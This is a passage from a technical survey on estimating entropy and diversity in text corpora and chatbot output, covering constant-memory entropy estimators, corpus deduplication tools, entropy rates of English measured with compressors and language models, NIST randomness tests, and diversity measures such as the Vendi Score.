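Suppose N is 10, the algorithm draws "apple", and seven of the next ten answers are "apple". The round contributes ln(10/8), or 0.22 nats, where the true surprise is 0.36. Adding 1 to the count keeps the logarithm finite when a symbol doesn't recur, but it lowers the estimate by at most k/N on average, where k is the number of possible symbols. For an error of ε, the paper sets N = 2k/ε, which limits this bias to ε/2. It sets R = 4 ln²(1 + 2k/ε)/ε², which keeps the random error within ε/2 with probability at least two thirds.

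For 50,000 token types and an error of 0.5 nats, N is 200,000 and R is about 2,400, so the constant-space algorithm needs about 480 million draws. mC4-en has thousands of times that many tokens, but the guarantee assumes independent draws, and neighbouring tokens are not independent. A table of 50,000 counts takes only 400 kilobytes, and with it 100,000 independent draws are enough, so the constant-space algorithm uses nearly 5,000 times as much data to save that memory. With 100,000 draws, the plug-in's bias is at most ln 1.5, or 0.41 nats, and its random error is much smaller.

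With a trillion possible phrases, the table becomes too large, and an algorithm that needs only 20 words of memory would use far less space. But each round now takes N = 4 trillion draws, which is more than the number of tokens in mC4-en. The algorithm needs about 13,500 rounds, or 5 × 10¹⁶ draws in total, about 20,000 times the number of tokens in mC4-en. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the full Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, at about a petabyte. Even if every byte counted as a draw, the archive would supply only about a fiftieth of the draws needed.

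The guarantee therefore helps least when memory is short, because the number of draws grows with the number of possible items, and so does the size of the table. Rereading the corpus doesn't remove this limit. Random positions in a fixed corpus are independent draws from that corpus, so taking more draws improves the estimate of its empirical entropy but adds no new information about the source.

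These are worst-case figures for the simplest version of the algorithm. In later versions, Acharya and colleagues reduce the number of draws by handling common and rare symbols separately. Common symbols recur quickly, so a shorter window is enough for them. Rare symbols need a long window but fewer rounds, because their surprises lie in a narrower range. The number of draws falls to k ln²(1/ε)/ε³, ignoring constants.

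*Estimation of Entropy in Constant Space with Improved Sample Complexity* (Aliakbarpour, McGregor and colleagues, 2022) replaces the fixed window with a waiting time. The algorithm draws a symbol, then keeps drawing until that symbol has recurred t times. If the symbol has probability p and this takes X draws, X/t estimates 1/p, and ln(X/t) estimates the surprise. A few extra draws then correct most of the remaining bias. The wait for a symbol with probability p averages t/p draws, and the algorithm picks that symbol with probability p, so each of the k symbols adds t draws to the average round, which takes tk draws in total. Since t only has to grow with the square of log(1/ε), the number of draws falls to about k/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Aliakbarpour and colleagues conjecture that this is close to the best possible with constant memory.

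The improvement is large for small errors but not for the trillion phrases. At an error of 0.5 nats, k/ε² is 4 trillion even without constants or logarithms, which is more than mC4-en holds. Ignoring constants, the sample-optimal estimators from the previous section would need only about 70 billion draws, but they would have to store nearly that many words.

Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2024), in *Memory Complexity of Estimating Entropy and Mutual Information*, almost completely determine how little memory is enough to estimate entropy when draws are unlimited. Their algorithm uses Morris counters, which count approximately. A Morris counter in state s moves to state s + 1 with probability 2^(−s) at each event, so leaving each state takes about twice as many events as leaving the one before. After a million events, its state is near 20. The state is therefore close to the base-2 logarithm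 of the count, which is what an entropy estimate needs. One counter acts as a clock, and another records how often a symbol held in memory recurs. The difference between them, after correcting for a known offset, estimates log p, where p is the symbol's probability.

Their lower bound for a machine with an error of ε bits is k(1 − 2√(ε ln 2)) distinct memory states, when ε is below about 0.36. For a trillion phrases and an error of 0.1 bits, that is about 39 bits of memory, roughly what it takes to store the identity of a single phrase. Their algorithm gets within a modest factor of this bound, but again needs a lot of data. In a simulation with 1,000 equally likely symbols, the machine was still off by about 0.15 bits after 10¹¹ draws, or 100 million for each symbol. Little is settled between these extremes. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*,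 know of no non-trivial estimation problem for which anyone has worked out the full trade-off between draws and memory.

### Counting in practice

Audits of real corpora mostly rely on counts. The useful count that needs the fewest computing resources is the number of distinct items, and HyperLogLog is a standard sketch for estimating it. A hash function turns each item into a random-looking string of bits that is always the same for that item. A string that starts with twenty zeros turns up about once in a million distinct items, so the longest run of leading zeros indicates how many distinct items have been processed. An estimate from a single longest run would be very noisy, so HyperLogLog divides the items among thousands of small registers, stores the longest run in each, and combines the stored values. With 16,384 registers it takes 12 kilobytes and has a typical error of about 0.8%.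 Two machines merge their sketches by keeping the larger value in each register. The number of distinct items is the Hill number of order 0, so its logarithm is only an upper limit on the empirical entropy.

Auditors also look for duplicates. To find exact copies, Elazar and colleagues computed a short fingerprint (an MD5 hash) of each document and counted matching fingerprints. Comparing the full texts of C4, another web corpus, would have required more than 800 gigabytes of memory, while 16-byte fingerprints of its 365 million documents take about 6 gigabytes. More than 60% of the documents in The Pile, a widely used training corpus, were duplicates, as were about half of those in another corpus, RedPajama. The same fingerprint counts give the entropy over documents, but entropy is not a sensitive measure of duplication. If every document in a corpus of a billion appears twice, the entropy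 is 20.0 nats, compared with 20.7 if all the documents were distinct. The effective number of documents halves, but the entropy falls by only 3%, so a streaming estimate with a relative error of 5% could miss the change.

Fingerprints don't match if a single character differs, so finding near-duplicates requires another method, MinHash. It splits each document into short overlapping phrases, hashes every phrase to a number and keeps the smallest. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their overlap, meaning the number of phrases found in both divided by the number found in either. The share of matches across 128 hash functions estimates an overlap of 80% to within about 3.5 percentage points. MinHash only measures overlap between pairs of documents, so computing an entropy also requires grouping the near-duplicates and using the sizes of the groups.

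To count common phrases, Elazar and colleagues used a table of hashed counts on a machine with 224 processors and 882 gigabytes of memory. The table has a fixed size, and phrases that land in the same slot share a count. Entropy computed from the table is too low, because merging two outcomes can never raise entropy. The computed entropy also can't exceed the logarithm of the number of slots.

Subsampling is the simplest method, and it works very well for single tokens. With ten million tokens drawn from random positions in a corpus with 50,000 token types, the plug-in entropy estimate has a bias of only 0.0025 nats. Subsampling fails for phrases because the plug-in estimate from ten million phrases can't exceed ln(10⁷), or 16.1 nats, even if the corpus has a phrase entropy of 27 nats. It also hides duplicates. In a 1% sample of a corpus where every document appears twice, only about 1% of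 the sampled documents have their duplicate in the sample.

A phrase index keeps all of the text. The original infini-gram sorts every position in a corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. This puts all occurrences of a phrase in one block, whose length is the count. According to Xu and colleagues, it covered 12 terabytes of text with an index six times the size of the text. Their version, infini-gram mini, stores a compressed rearrangement of the text and only a fraction of the sorted positions, and recovers the other positions when a query needs them. Its index is 0.44 times the size of the text. Indexing 46 terabytes took 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors. Counting a string of up to ten characters takes at most 0.4 seconds, and counting one of 1,000 characters takes 8 to 25 seconds, depending on the corpus.

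| Method | What it returns | Size or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Table of token counts | entropy | 400 kilobytes for 50,000 types |
| Clifford and Cosma's sketch | entropy of the data seen, within 0.1 nats | under 30 kilobytes, but thousands of updates per token |
| HyperLogLog | number of distinct items | 12 kilobytes for a typical error of 0.8% |
| MinHash | overlap between documents | 128 numbers per document |
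| Hashed counts | approximate counts, and an entropy that is too low | as much memory as is available |
| Infini-gram mini | exact count of one phrase | 0.44 bytes per byte of text |

An index can also be used to estimate entropy. The method picks a random position in the corpus, looks up how often the phrase at that position occurs, and takes the logarithm of the total number of phrases divided by that count. The average of this logarithm over all positions is exactly the empirical entropy, so the average over a random sample estimates it. This is the constant-space algorithm, except that a lookup replaces the slow step of waiting for the symbol to recur. Chakrabarti and colleagues credit Batu and co-workers with earlier work on this setting, in which an algorithm can both draw samples and ask for exact probabilities. If the logarithms have a standard deviation of 5 nats, 2,500 lookups give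 a typical error of 0.1 nats. At a second or two per phrase, that takes about an hour, in addition to the weeks needed to build the index.

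## Estimating entropy when the data are not independent

Suppose a chatbot's answers alternate forever between "apple" and "fig". Each makes up half the answers, so the plug-in entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. But a user who has seen one answer can predict all the later ones. The plug-in estimate misses this because it counts the answers and ignores their order.

The entropy rate takes order into account by measuring the average uncertainty about the next symbol given everything before it. Equivalently, it is the entropy of a very long stretch divided by its length. A stretch of n alternating answers can only be one of two sequences, depending on which fruit comes first, so its entropy is at most 1 bit. That is at most 1/n bits per answer, which approaches zero as n grows. For independent draws, the entropy rate equals the ordinary entropy, and dependence can only lower it.

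The entropy rate is a fixed number if the source is stationary, meaning that the probability of a given pattern is the same at every point in the sequence. Guarantees for estimates from a single sequence usually also require mixing, meaning that the influence of past symbols fades. Suppose a chatbot switches between two modes about once in a million answers. In one mode it always answers "apple", and in the other it picks among four fruits with equal probability. Its entropy rate is about 1 bit per answer, the average of 0 and 2. But a sample of 10,000 answers nearly always falls within one mode, so the estimate will be close to 0 or 2 bits, and the error can't be detected from the sample alone.

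### Counting blocks and transitions

The most direct estimator counts blocks of consecutive symbols. The entropy of pairs minus the entropy of single symbols is the uncertainty about a symbol given the one before it. In the alternating sequence, "apple, fig" and "fig, apple" each make up half of the pairs. Pairs and single symbols both have an entropy of 1 bit, so the difference is zero, which is correct because each symbol determines the next.

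Sources with a longer memory require longer blocks, but any finite sample is too small once the blocks are long enough. When nearly every block in the sample is distinct, lengthening the blocks adds almost nothing to their measured entropy, and the estimated rate falls to about zero. This happens even with ten million fair coin tosses when the blocks are about 30 tosses long. An estimated rate that falls as the blocks get longer can therefore mean either that the source has a long memory or that the sample is too small.

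In *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space*, Han, Jiao and colleagues (2018) work out how much data is needed to estimate entropy when the data have the simplest kind of memory. In a Markov chain, the next symbol depends only on the current one, called the state. Their estimator collects all the symbols that followed each state, estimates the entropy of each collection, and averages the results, weighted by how often each state occurred. The symbols that follow a given state behave like independent draws, so any entropy estimator for independent samples can be used on each collection.

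For a Markov chain with S states, the plug-in estimator needs more than about S² observations, because there are about S² transition probabilities. The minimax estimators need about S²/log S, and no method can do better in general. Ignoring constants, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens requires 2.5 billion observations for the plug-in estimator and about 230 million for the minimax estimators, compared with about 4,600 if the draws were known to be independent. The plug-in estimate can be far too low even when the source has no memory. According to a bound in the paper, if 100 million tokens are drawn independently and uniformly from this vocabulary, the plug-in estimate is on average at least 3.2 nats below the true value of 10.8.

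These results require the chain to mix fast enough, as measured by its relaxation time, which is roughly the number of steps over which the past loses its influence. For a source that switches between two modes with probability s at each step, the relaxation time is 1/(2s), so one switch in a million answers gives 500,000 steps. The guarantee of about S²/log S observations holds for relaxation times up to the order of S/ln³ S, which for 50,000 tokens is about 40 steps, again ignoring constants. Slower mixing mainly makes the estimate more variable. The average error of the plug-in still approaches zero for any stationary chain once the observations far outnumber S².

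English doesn't meet these conditions. The guarantee covers reversible chains, which have the same statistics when read backwards, but "of the" is much more common than "the of". Each token in English also depends on more than the one before it. A chain can capture some of this dependence if its states are pairs or triples of tokens, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already gives 2.5 billion pairs. Ignoring the earlier tokens gives an estimate of the entropy of a token given only the previous one, which is higher than the entropy rate.

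### Compressors and language models

A compressor can be used to estimate the entropy rate without a table of blocks. No lossless compressor can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of its input, so the compressed size per symbol is, on average, an upper bound on the entropy rate. Han and colleagues note that some compressors, called universal codes, approach the entropy rate as the sequence grows, but that most of the theory doesn't cover how close they get on samples of realistic size.

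Lempel-Ziv compressors replace a stretch of text with a pointer to an earlier occurrence, and the lengths of these matches also give an estimate of the entropy rate. A source with an entropy rate of h bits per symbol produces about 2^(hL) typical strings of length L, so a string of that length has probably appeared before once the number n of earlier symbols reaches 2^(hL). The longest match is therefore about log₂(n)/h symbols long, and dividing log₂(n) by the average match length estimates h. For example, with a million earlier characters, log₂(n) is about 20, so an average match of ten characters gives an estimate of 2 bits per character. In the alternating sequence, matches extend to the end of the data, so the estimate goes to zero as the sequence grows.

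Estimators based on match lengths require a stationary source. They also need a very long sequence, because match lengths grow only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. Practical compressors can also produce estimates far above the entropy rate. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) quotes 2.58 bits per byte for gzip on Wikipedia text, compared with 0.85 for a compressor built on a language model. gzip searches only the previous 32 kilobytes for repeats, so it misses copies of a document that are further apart.

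A language model can estimate the entropy rate directly. Its cross-entropy on a text is the source's entropy rate plus a penalty for the model's errors. The penalty is never negative, so the cross-entropy is an upper bound on the entropy rate, apart from sampling error. The bound requires text that was held out of the model's training data, because a model that has memorised a passage assigns high probability to each token, even if the passage was unpredictable when it was written.

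The model's token entropy, which measures uncertainty under the model's own probabilities, doesn't provide such a bound, because an overconfident model has low token entropy but high cross-entropy. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026) reports both quantities for four models. Token entropy and cross-entropy agreed closely at long contexts for three of them, but for Qwen3 8B the token entropy was systematically lower.

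### How predictable English is

Shannon (1951) had people guess the next letter of an English text from the letters before it. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, recount that the uncertainty fell as readers saw more text, up to about 100 letters, and that Shannon put the entropy rate between 0.6 and 1.0 bits per letter. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space would allow at most 4.75 bits per letter. Hilberg later argued that the same data fit a curve in which uncertainty falls as one over the square root of the context length, which would make the entropy rate of English zero. Long texts would still contain new information, but less and less per letter.

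Language models give similar estimates. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, measured the cross-entropy of Llama-3.3-70B on 925 Reddit stories and found 2.56 nats, or 3.69 bits, per token. They assume three to four characters per token, which gives 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character. Scheibner and colleagues found 4.79 characters per token for another model on web text, and at that ratio the same result would be 0.77 bits per character. Comparisons between models should therefore use bits per character or per byte, converted with each model's own ratio. In English text, a byte is nearly always one character.

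| Estimator | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People guessing letters (Shannon) | printed English | 0.6 to 1.0 bits per letter |
| gzip | Wikipedia | 2.58 bits per byte |
| Compressor built on a language model | Wikipedia | 0.85 bits per byte |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 925 Reddit stories | about 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character |
| DeepSeek V3 | excerpts from The Pile | 0.55 bits per byte |
| Llama 3.1 405B | excerpts from The Pile | 0.54 bits per byte |

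The two lowest figures, which Badger and Neligeorge quote, may not be valid bounds, because the models may have seen parts of The Pile in training. Zhong and colleagues found that the entropy rate rises from children's stories to fiction and poetry, so a change in the mix of genres alone can change a corpus's entropy rate.

Researchers do not yet know whether the estimate levels off at long contexts. Scheibner and colleagues ran their four models on the web corpus C4, averaging over 30,000 strings of up to 4,096 tokens. The cross-entropy per character was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, and three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. Part of the fall came from a growing share of tokens that the models could predict with near certainty. Poetry was less predictable, and its cross-entropy seemed to level off, though the poetry strings had only 2,048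 tokens. The differences between genres could come from the texts or from the models' training data.

They also checked for long-range dependence without using a model. The mutual information between two characters is the average number of bits that knowing one saves in describing the other. In C4 it declined very slowly with distance and remained measurable between characters thousands of positions apart. Such dependence can arise without distant characters influencing each other directly, because a text's topic affects all of its words. A reader who has seen more of the text can identify the topic better.

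In the C4 test, the characters with the longest contexts were also the ones furthest into the document, and later passages could simply be easier to predict. Lufkin and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the same 32 tokens repeatedly while giving the model more and more of the preceding text. With four base models of up to 70 billion parameters, they found that more distant text still helped at every length they measured. The saving from each doubling of the context shrank by a roughly constant factor. If C is the context length, such a pattern gives

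h(C) = h∞ + K·C^(−η)

where h∞ is the entropy rate, and K and η are positive constants.

The curve keeps falling whatever the value of h∞, so a continuing fall doesn't show whether the entropy rate is zero. Suppose that η is 0.5 and that going from 1,000 to 2,000 bytes of context lowers the curve by 0.02 bits per byte. The next two doublings then lower it by 0.014 and 0.010, and all the doublings, including the first, lower it by only 0.07 in total. A monitor must therefore keep the context length fixed, or a change in the length of documents could look like a change in the source.

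### Model text against human text

In *Entropy in Large Language Models*, Scharringhausen (2026) used block counting to compare model output with human text from the Open American National Corpus. He asked 18 models to write essays about countries, capitals, apples, animals and physical constants, at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.5. He estimated the uncertainty at context lengths of one to six, fitted an exponential curve and took its limit as the entropy rate. The estimated rate was 0.574 bits per word for the model essays, or 0.618 excluding those at the highest temperature, compared with 0.716 for written English and 1.255 for transcribed speech.

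These numbers are too low to be entropy rates. Even Shannon's lower figure of 0.6 bits per letter comes to about 3 bits per word. Scharringhausen acknowledges that the samples were too small for the longer contexts, and the results at a temperature of 1.5 confirm that the method fails for those contexts. Essays generated at that temperature should have been the most random, but the estimates for both model families were negative, which is impossible for an entropy rate. One sample had only 140,000 words, but the other had 10.6 million.

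The prompts are a more likely explanation than sample size alone for why the models scored lower than people. More data normally reduces the downward bias, and the model essays had 101.5 million words in total, compared with 11.5 million for written English and 3.1 million for speech. Every model received the same instruction with the same list of about 1,070 subjects, at several temperatures, so the collection contains many essays on the same subject, while the human corpus covers many genres. The result is consistent with model text being more repetitive, but a fair test would have people and models write about the same subjects at the same length.

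### Copies, clusters and drift

Essays about the same apple are an example of clustered data. Each essay adds less information than an independent one would, and the same is true of copied web pages or answers from one conversation. Suppose that n observations come in clusters of m, and that r is the correlation between two members of the same cluster. The variance of their average is then 1 + (m − 1)r times as large as for independent observations, which gives an effective sample size of

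n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With m = 10 and r = 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so 10,000 documents count as about 1,800 independent ones. If the documents in each cluster are exact copies, r is 1 and each cluster counts as one document.

Clustering also increases the bias of entropy estimates, because the plug-in estimate falls short by an amount that depends on how much the observed frequencies scatter, and clustering increases that scatter. With 100 equally likely answers and 1,000 independent draws, the shortfall is about 0.05 nats. If the draws come in conversations of ten with r = 0.5 for every answer, the effective sample size is 182 and the shortfall grows to roughly 0.27 nats. In real data r differs between outcomes, so a correction based on a single effective sample size is only rough.

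The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass can fail completely. Copying every document would leave none that appears exactly once, so the estimate would fall to zero without a single new document. Markov sequences have a similar problem when the source tends to repeat itself. Consider ten answers from a chatbot that gives each answer twice:

apple, apple, fig, fig, mango, mango, apple, apple, plum, plum

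No answer appears exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is zero. A better method removes each answer together with its immediate neighbours and checks whether the same fruit appears in the rest of the sample. It always does for apples but never for the six answers that are figs, mangoes or plums, so the estimate becomes 6/10. This correction is right because the chatbot made only five choices, and three of them were fruits it chose only once. For a general Markov chain, the removed window should be long enough that the remaining answers barely depend on the removed one. If the chain mixes very slowly, the window would have to be so long that little of the sample would be left.

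The share of equal pairs needs a similar adjustment. Two answers from the same conversation match more often than two from different conversations, so a monitor measuring variety across conversations should compare only answers from different ones.

An analyst can estimate the margin of error with the block bootstrap. It draws whole conversations, rather than single answers, at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original sample, recomputes the entropy, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the results estimates the standard error. For one long sequence, the blocks are stretches of consecutive symbols, which must be longer than the distance over which symbols depend on each other but short enough to leave many blocks. The bootstrap doesn't remove the bias. Each resample leaves out about a third of the blocks, so the resampled entropies tend to be even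 lower than the original estimate.

If the source changes over time, pooling the data can hide the change. If a chatbot always answers "apple" in January and always "fig" in February, its answers have zero entropy in each month, but the pooled answers have an entropy of 1 bit. A corpus whose mix of websites drifts has the same problem. A monitor should estimate entropy in separate time windows. The windows should contain equal numbers of observations, because otherwise a change in bias could look like a change in the source. Shorter windows let the monitor detect a change sooner, but their estimates have a larger bias.

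### Entropy tests in random-number hardware

Random-number hardware often produces dependent samples too, and the NIST standard by Turan and colleagues has a separate track for such devices. This track applies up to ten estimators of min-entropy to the same data and takes the lowest result. The final assessment also can't exceed the designers' own estimate. Three of the estimators, including the Markov estimator below, apply only to binary data.

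The simplest of the ten estimators uses the share of the most common value, with a margin for sampling error. For the chatbot that gave "apple" seven times in ten, the margin is so wide that the estimate is zero. With 700 apples in 1,000 answers, the estimate is 0.44 bits, slightly below the 0.51 that the raw share would give. This estimator ignores order, so it would give close to 1 bit for a long enough sample of the alternating sequence.

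The Markov estimator counts how often each value follows each other value, finds the most probable sequence of 128 values, and divides its surprise by 128. In the alternating sequence, the first answer has a probability of one half and every later answer is certain. The most probable sequence therefore has a surprise of 1 bit, or about 0.008 bits per answer. The standard uses the lowest of its estimates, so the high estimate from the first method does not affect the result.

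Taking the minimum is a precaution and doesn't guarantee a correct result. In *Entropy Bounds and Statistical Tests*, Hagerty and Draper developed the collision and compression estimators on which two of the ten are based. Their proofs require independent draws, and they point out that when outputs are dependent, the whole block must count as one outcome. Turan and colleagues accept that dependence can make individual estimates too high. They rely on a large and varied set of estimators to make a serious overestimate unlikely, and warn that the tests don't replace an analysis of the noise source.

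The tests that run during operation need very little memory. The one for subtler losses of entropy, called the adaptive proportion test, works as follows for non-binary data:

1. Store the next sample.
2. Count how often its value appears in a window of 512 samples, including the first.
3. Raise an alarm if the count reaches a cutoff, and otherwise start again with a new sample.

At a false-alarm probability of about one in a million, the cutoff is 177 for a source with 2 bits of min-entropy per sample and 410 for one with 0.5 bits. The fruit-naming chatbot, at 0.51 bits, would answer "apple" about 358 times in a typical window. The test only has to store one sample value, a count, and a position in the window. However, the cutoffs come from a formula for independent samples. If answers tend to come in runs, the counts vary more and false alarms become more frequent.

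Several parts of this design could carry over to language models. The tests that run during operation need little memory, and engineers can set their thresholds in advance for known failures. The standard compares a device with its own assessed entropy, since a working noise source would almost always fail a test for perfect randomness. Its restart test also suits chatbots, which start afresh with every conversation. Testers restart the device 1,000 times and record 1,000 samples each time. They then estimate the entropy twice, first with the samples in order restart by restart, then with all the first samples followed by all the second samples, and so on. The device fails if either result is less than half the initial estimate. For a chatbot, the second estimate would reveal if every conversation opened the same way, even if each one was varied as a whole.

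Other parts of the standard don't suit language model output. The standard requires a stationary source, while a chatbot's users and topics change from day to day. It reduces the data to at most 256 different symbols, while a model's vocabulary can have 50,000 or more. Its estimators work well when entropy is above 0.1 bits per sample, but many tokens in ordinary text are almost certain. It also takes the minimum of its estimates because it was designed for a setting where overestimating entropy is the dangerous mistake. A monitor that uses this minimum could miss an unusual rise in entropy, such as when a model starts producing gibberish, because one low estimate would hide the increase in the others.

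### Noise that looks like information

No practical statistical test can detect every kind of predictability. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that expands a small random seed into a long string of bits. The string has no more entropy than the seed, so its entropy per bit is close to zero. But if the generator is good, no feasible computation can distinguish the string from true noise without knowing the seed. The upper bound from a compressor or a language model would then be close to the maximum of 1 bit of entropy per bit of the string, far above the true value.

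*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines information relative to an observer with limited computing power. It divides the information in data into epiplexity, which is the structure the observer can learn, and time-bounded entropy, which is what remains unpredictable to the observer. The paper defines both using the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within the computing limit. That description consists of the model, whose information is the epiplexity, and whatever the model fails to predict, which is the time-bounded entropy.

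A rough way to measure epiplexity is to plot a model's cross-entropy as it trains. The area between this curve and its final level approximates how much the model has learned. On uniformly random bytes, the best possible cross-entropy is 8 bits per byte, which a model can reach by giving every byte the same probability, so it has almost nothing to learn. A file that repeats one line forever has an entropy rate of zero, and a model also learns it almost at once. English text has an entropy rate between these two but a much larger area, because models keep finding patterns in it for a long time.

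Finzi and colleagues give random access keys, hashes and images with shuffled pixels as examples of data with high entropy and almost no learnable structure. Such data can distort the measured entropy of a corpus. If English text has a cross-entropy of 1 bit per byte and random strings with 8 bits per byte replace a tenth of the corpus, the average rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7 bits per byte. Measured entropy rises by 70%, although the corpus contains less for a model to learn.

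## Measuring diversity when items resemble one another

Suppose a chatbot produces a thousand paraphrases of one sentence. Every string is different, so the plug-in entropy is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and the effective number is 1,000. A thousand answers on unrelated subjects would get the same values. Long texts rarely repeat word for word, so the entropy of whole texts mostly reflects the sample size. Hill numbers of every order have this problem. The remedies measure how similar two texts are, not only whether they are identical, and they differ in what they count as similar.

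### Similar wording

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Distinct-n is the number of distinct n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number of n-grams. "The cat sat" and "the cat ran" contain four 2-grams, of which three are distinct, so their distinct-2 is 0.75.

Distinct-n falls as texts get longer, because a longer text has more chances to repeat itself. If words come at random from a vocabulary of 1,000, a sample of 100 words has a distinct-1 of about 0.95, while a sample of 2,000 words from the same source has about 0.43. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives an adjusted version. It divides the number of different n-grams by the number that one would expect from N random draws out of V possible n-grams:

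V(1 − (1 − 1/V)^N)

Both samples then score about 1. Real words have very unequal frequencies, so the adjustment is only partial for real text.

Self-BLEU is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of a translation's n-grams also occur in a reference translation. Self-BLEU scores each of a model's answers using its other answers as references, then averages the scores, so a high value means repetitive output.

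A third measure is the compression ratio, the size of the combined texts divided by their size after gzip compression. Shaib and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, found that it correlates strongly with most n-gram measures and is far faster to compute. They also compress the sequence of parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), which detects repeated sentence patterns even when the words change. Reordering the documents can change the ratio, because gzip misses copies that are far apart.

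All of these measures count a good paraphrase as new text.

### Similar meaning

Embeddings allow texts to be compared by meaning. The cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. It is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The mean pairwise distance is the average of one minus this similarity over all pairs of texts.

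This average is hard to interpret for varied collections. If a large collection consists of m groups of equal size, with identical texts within each group and unrelated texts across groups, the mean distance is about 1 − 1/m. It is 0.995 for 200 groups and 0.990 for 100, so a collection could lose half its groups with almost no change in the average.

Clustering avoids this by sorting the embeddings into groups and computing the entropy of the group sizes. The exponential of that entropy is an effective number of groups. However, the result depends on how many groups the analyst chooses, or on how similar two texts must be to share a group.

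### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, define an effective number that needs no clusters. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a similarity kernel that gives 1 for any text compared with itself. It must be positive semidefinite, which guarantees that no eigenvalue in step 3 is negative. Cosine similarity meets both conditions.
2. Put the similarities of all pairs of n texts into an n × n matrix K, and divide every entry by n.
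3. Compute the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of K/n. Each one is the share of the collection that lies along one independent direction of variation. They add up to 1, because the n diagonal entries are each 1/n.
4. Treat the eigenvalues as probabilities, and take the exponential of their Shannon entropy.

VS = exp(Σ λᵢ ln(1/λᵢ))

If all n texts are unrelated, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. If all are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. With a kernel that gives 1 for the same fruit and 0 for different fruits, the ten fruit answers have nonzero eigenvalues 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the score is again 2.56.

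The kernel makes a difference when texts are partly similar. For example, a set might contain two texts about Paris and two about mangoes, with a similarity of s within each pair and 0 across pairs. Each pair contributes two eigenvalues, (1 + s)/4 for what its texts have in common and (1 − s)/4 for how they differ. If s is 1, the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the score is 2.0. If s is 0.5, they are 0.375, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.125, which gives an entropy of 1.26 nats and a score of 3.51. If s is 0.9, which might describe close paraphrases, the score is 2.44.

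Leinster and Cobbold had already built similarity into Hill numbers for ecology. Their method computes each text's average similarity to the whole collection, including itself. At order 1, the diversity is the exponential of the mean of ln(1/average similarity) across texts. In the example with s = 0.5, each text has an average similarity of (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.375, so the diversity is 1/0.375, or 2.67, compared with a Vendi Score of 3.51.

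The gap is easiest to explain at order 2, where Leinster and Cobbold's measure is one divided by the average similarity and the Vendi Score is one divided by the average squared similarity. Squaring turns a similarity of 0.5 into 0.25, so partial resemblance lowers the Vendi Score less. Neither value is the true number of texts, and a monitor should not compare one with the other.

Friedman and Dieng object that Leinster and Cobbold's measure ignores correlations between features. Suppose each text has a topic (fruit or cities) and a style (formal or casual), and that two texts have a similarity of 1 if they share both, 0.5 if they share one and 0 if they share neither. One collection has two formal fruit texts and two casual city texts. Another has one text for each of the four combinations. In both collections, every text has an average similarity of 0.5 to the collection, so Leinster and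 Cobbold's measure is 2. The Vendi Score is 2 for the first collection and 2.83 for the second, where topic and style vary independently. The mean pairwise distance is also the same for both collections.

### Hard cases

Differences in length can look like differences in diversity. Shaib and colleagues compared 500 human-written news articles with their human-written summaries, which were about a ninth as long. The compression ratio was 2.62 for the articles and 2.28 for the summaries, which suggests that the articles were more repetitive. After they cut all texts to the same length, the ratios were 2.27 and 2.19, so about three quarters of the gap had come from length. However, cutting hides repetition towards the end of long texts. Embedding models often cut texts too, because most have a maximum input length, as Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) note. Their software tool, *emb-diversity*,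 which offers 22 embedding-based measures, can embed a long text in pieces and combine the results.

Gibberish scores as more diverse on measures that compare wording. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, asked language models for sets of four sentences about the same everyday concepts and then shuffled the words within each sentence. For sentences from GPT-4-turbo, distinct-4 rose from 93% to 99.9%, and self-BLEU, reversed so that higher means more diverse, rose from 80 to 97. Measures based on embeddings hardly changed after shuffling. For example, the average cosine distance, multiplied by 100, went from 26.8 to 27.6, although it rose to 42.0 for grammatical sentences that made no sense. A monitor therefore needs a separate check of quality, because a model that has broken down can appear more diverse or unchanged.

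A single outlier affects some diversity measures much more than others. If 99 of 100 texts are identical and one is unrelated to them, the mean pairwise distance is 0.02 and the Vendi Score is 1.06. The largest pairwise distance, which some researchers use as a diversity measure, is 1, the same as if all 100 texts were unrelated. The effect also depends on the order of the Vendi Score, which in this example is 1.72 at order 0.1 and 1.01 at infinite order. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* extends the score to other orders and recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, because they respond more to rare items, and infinite order for detecting duplicates.

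Measures based on nearest neighbours can also mislead when a set contains near-duplicates. The Chamfer distance is the average distance from each text to the one most similar to it. Zhang and colleagues tested it on two kinds of four-sentence sets. The first kind had two sentences and a paraphrase of each, and its Chamfer distance (times 100) was 3.1. The second had one sentence, two paraphrases of it, and an unrelated version of the scene. Its distance was 9.5, because the unrelated sentence had no close neighbour. The Vendi Score was nearly the same for both, at 1.60 and 1.55.

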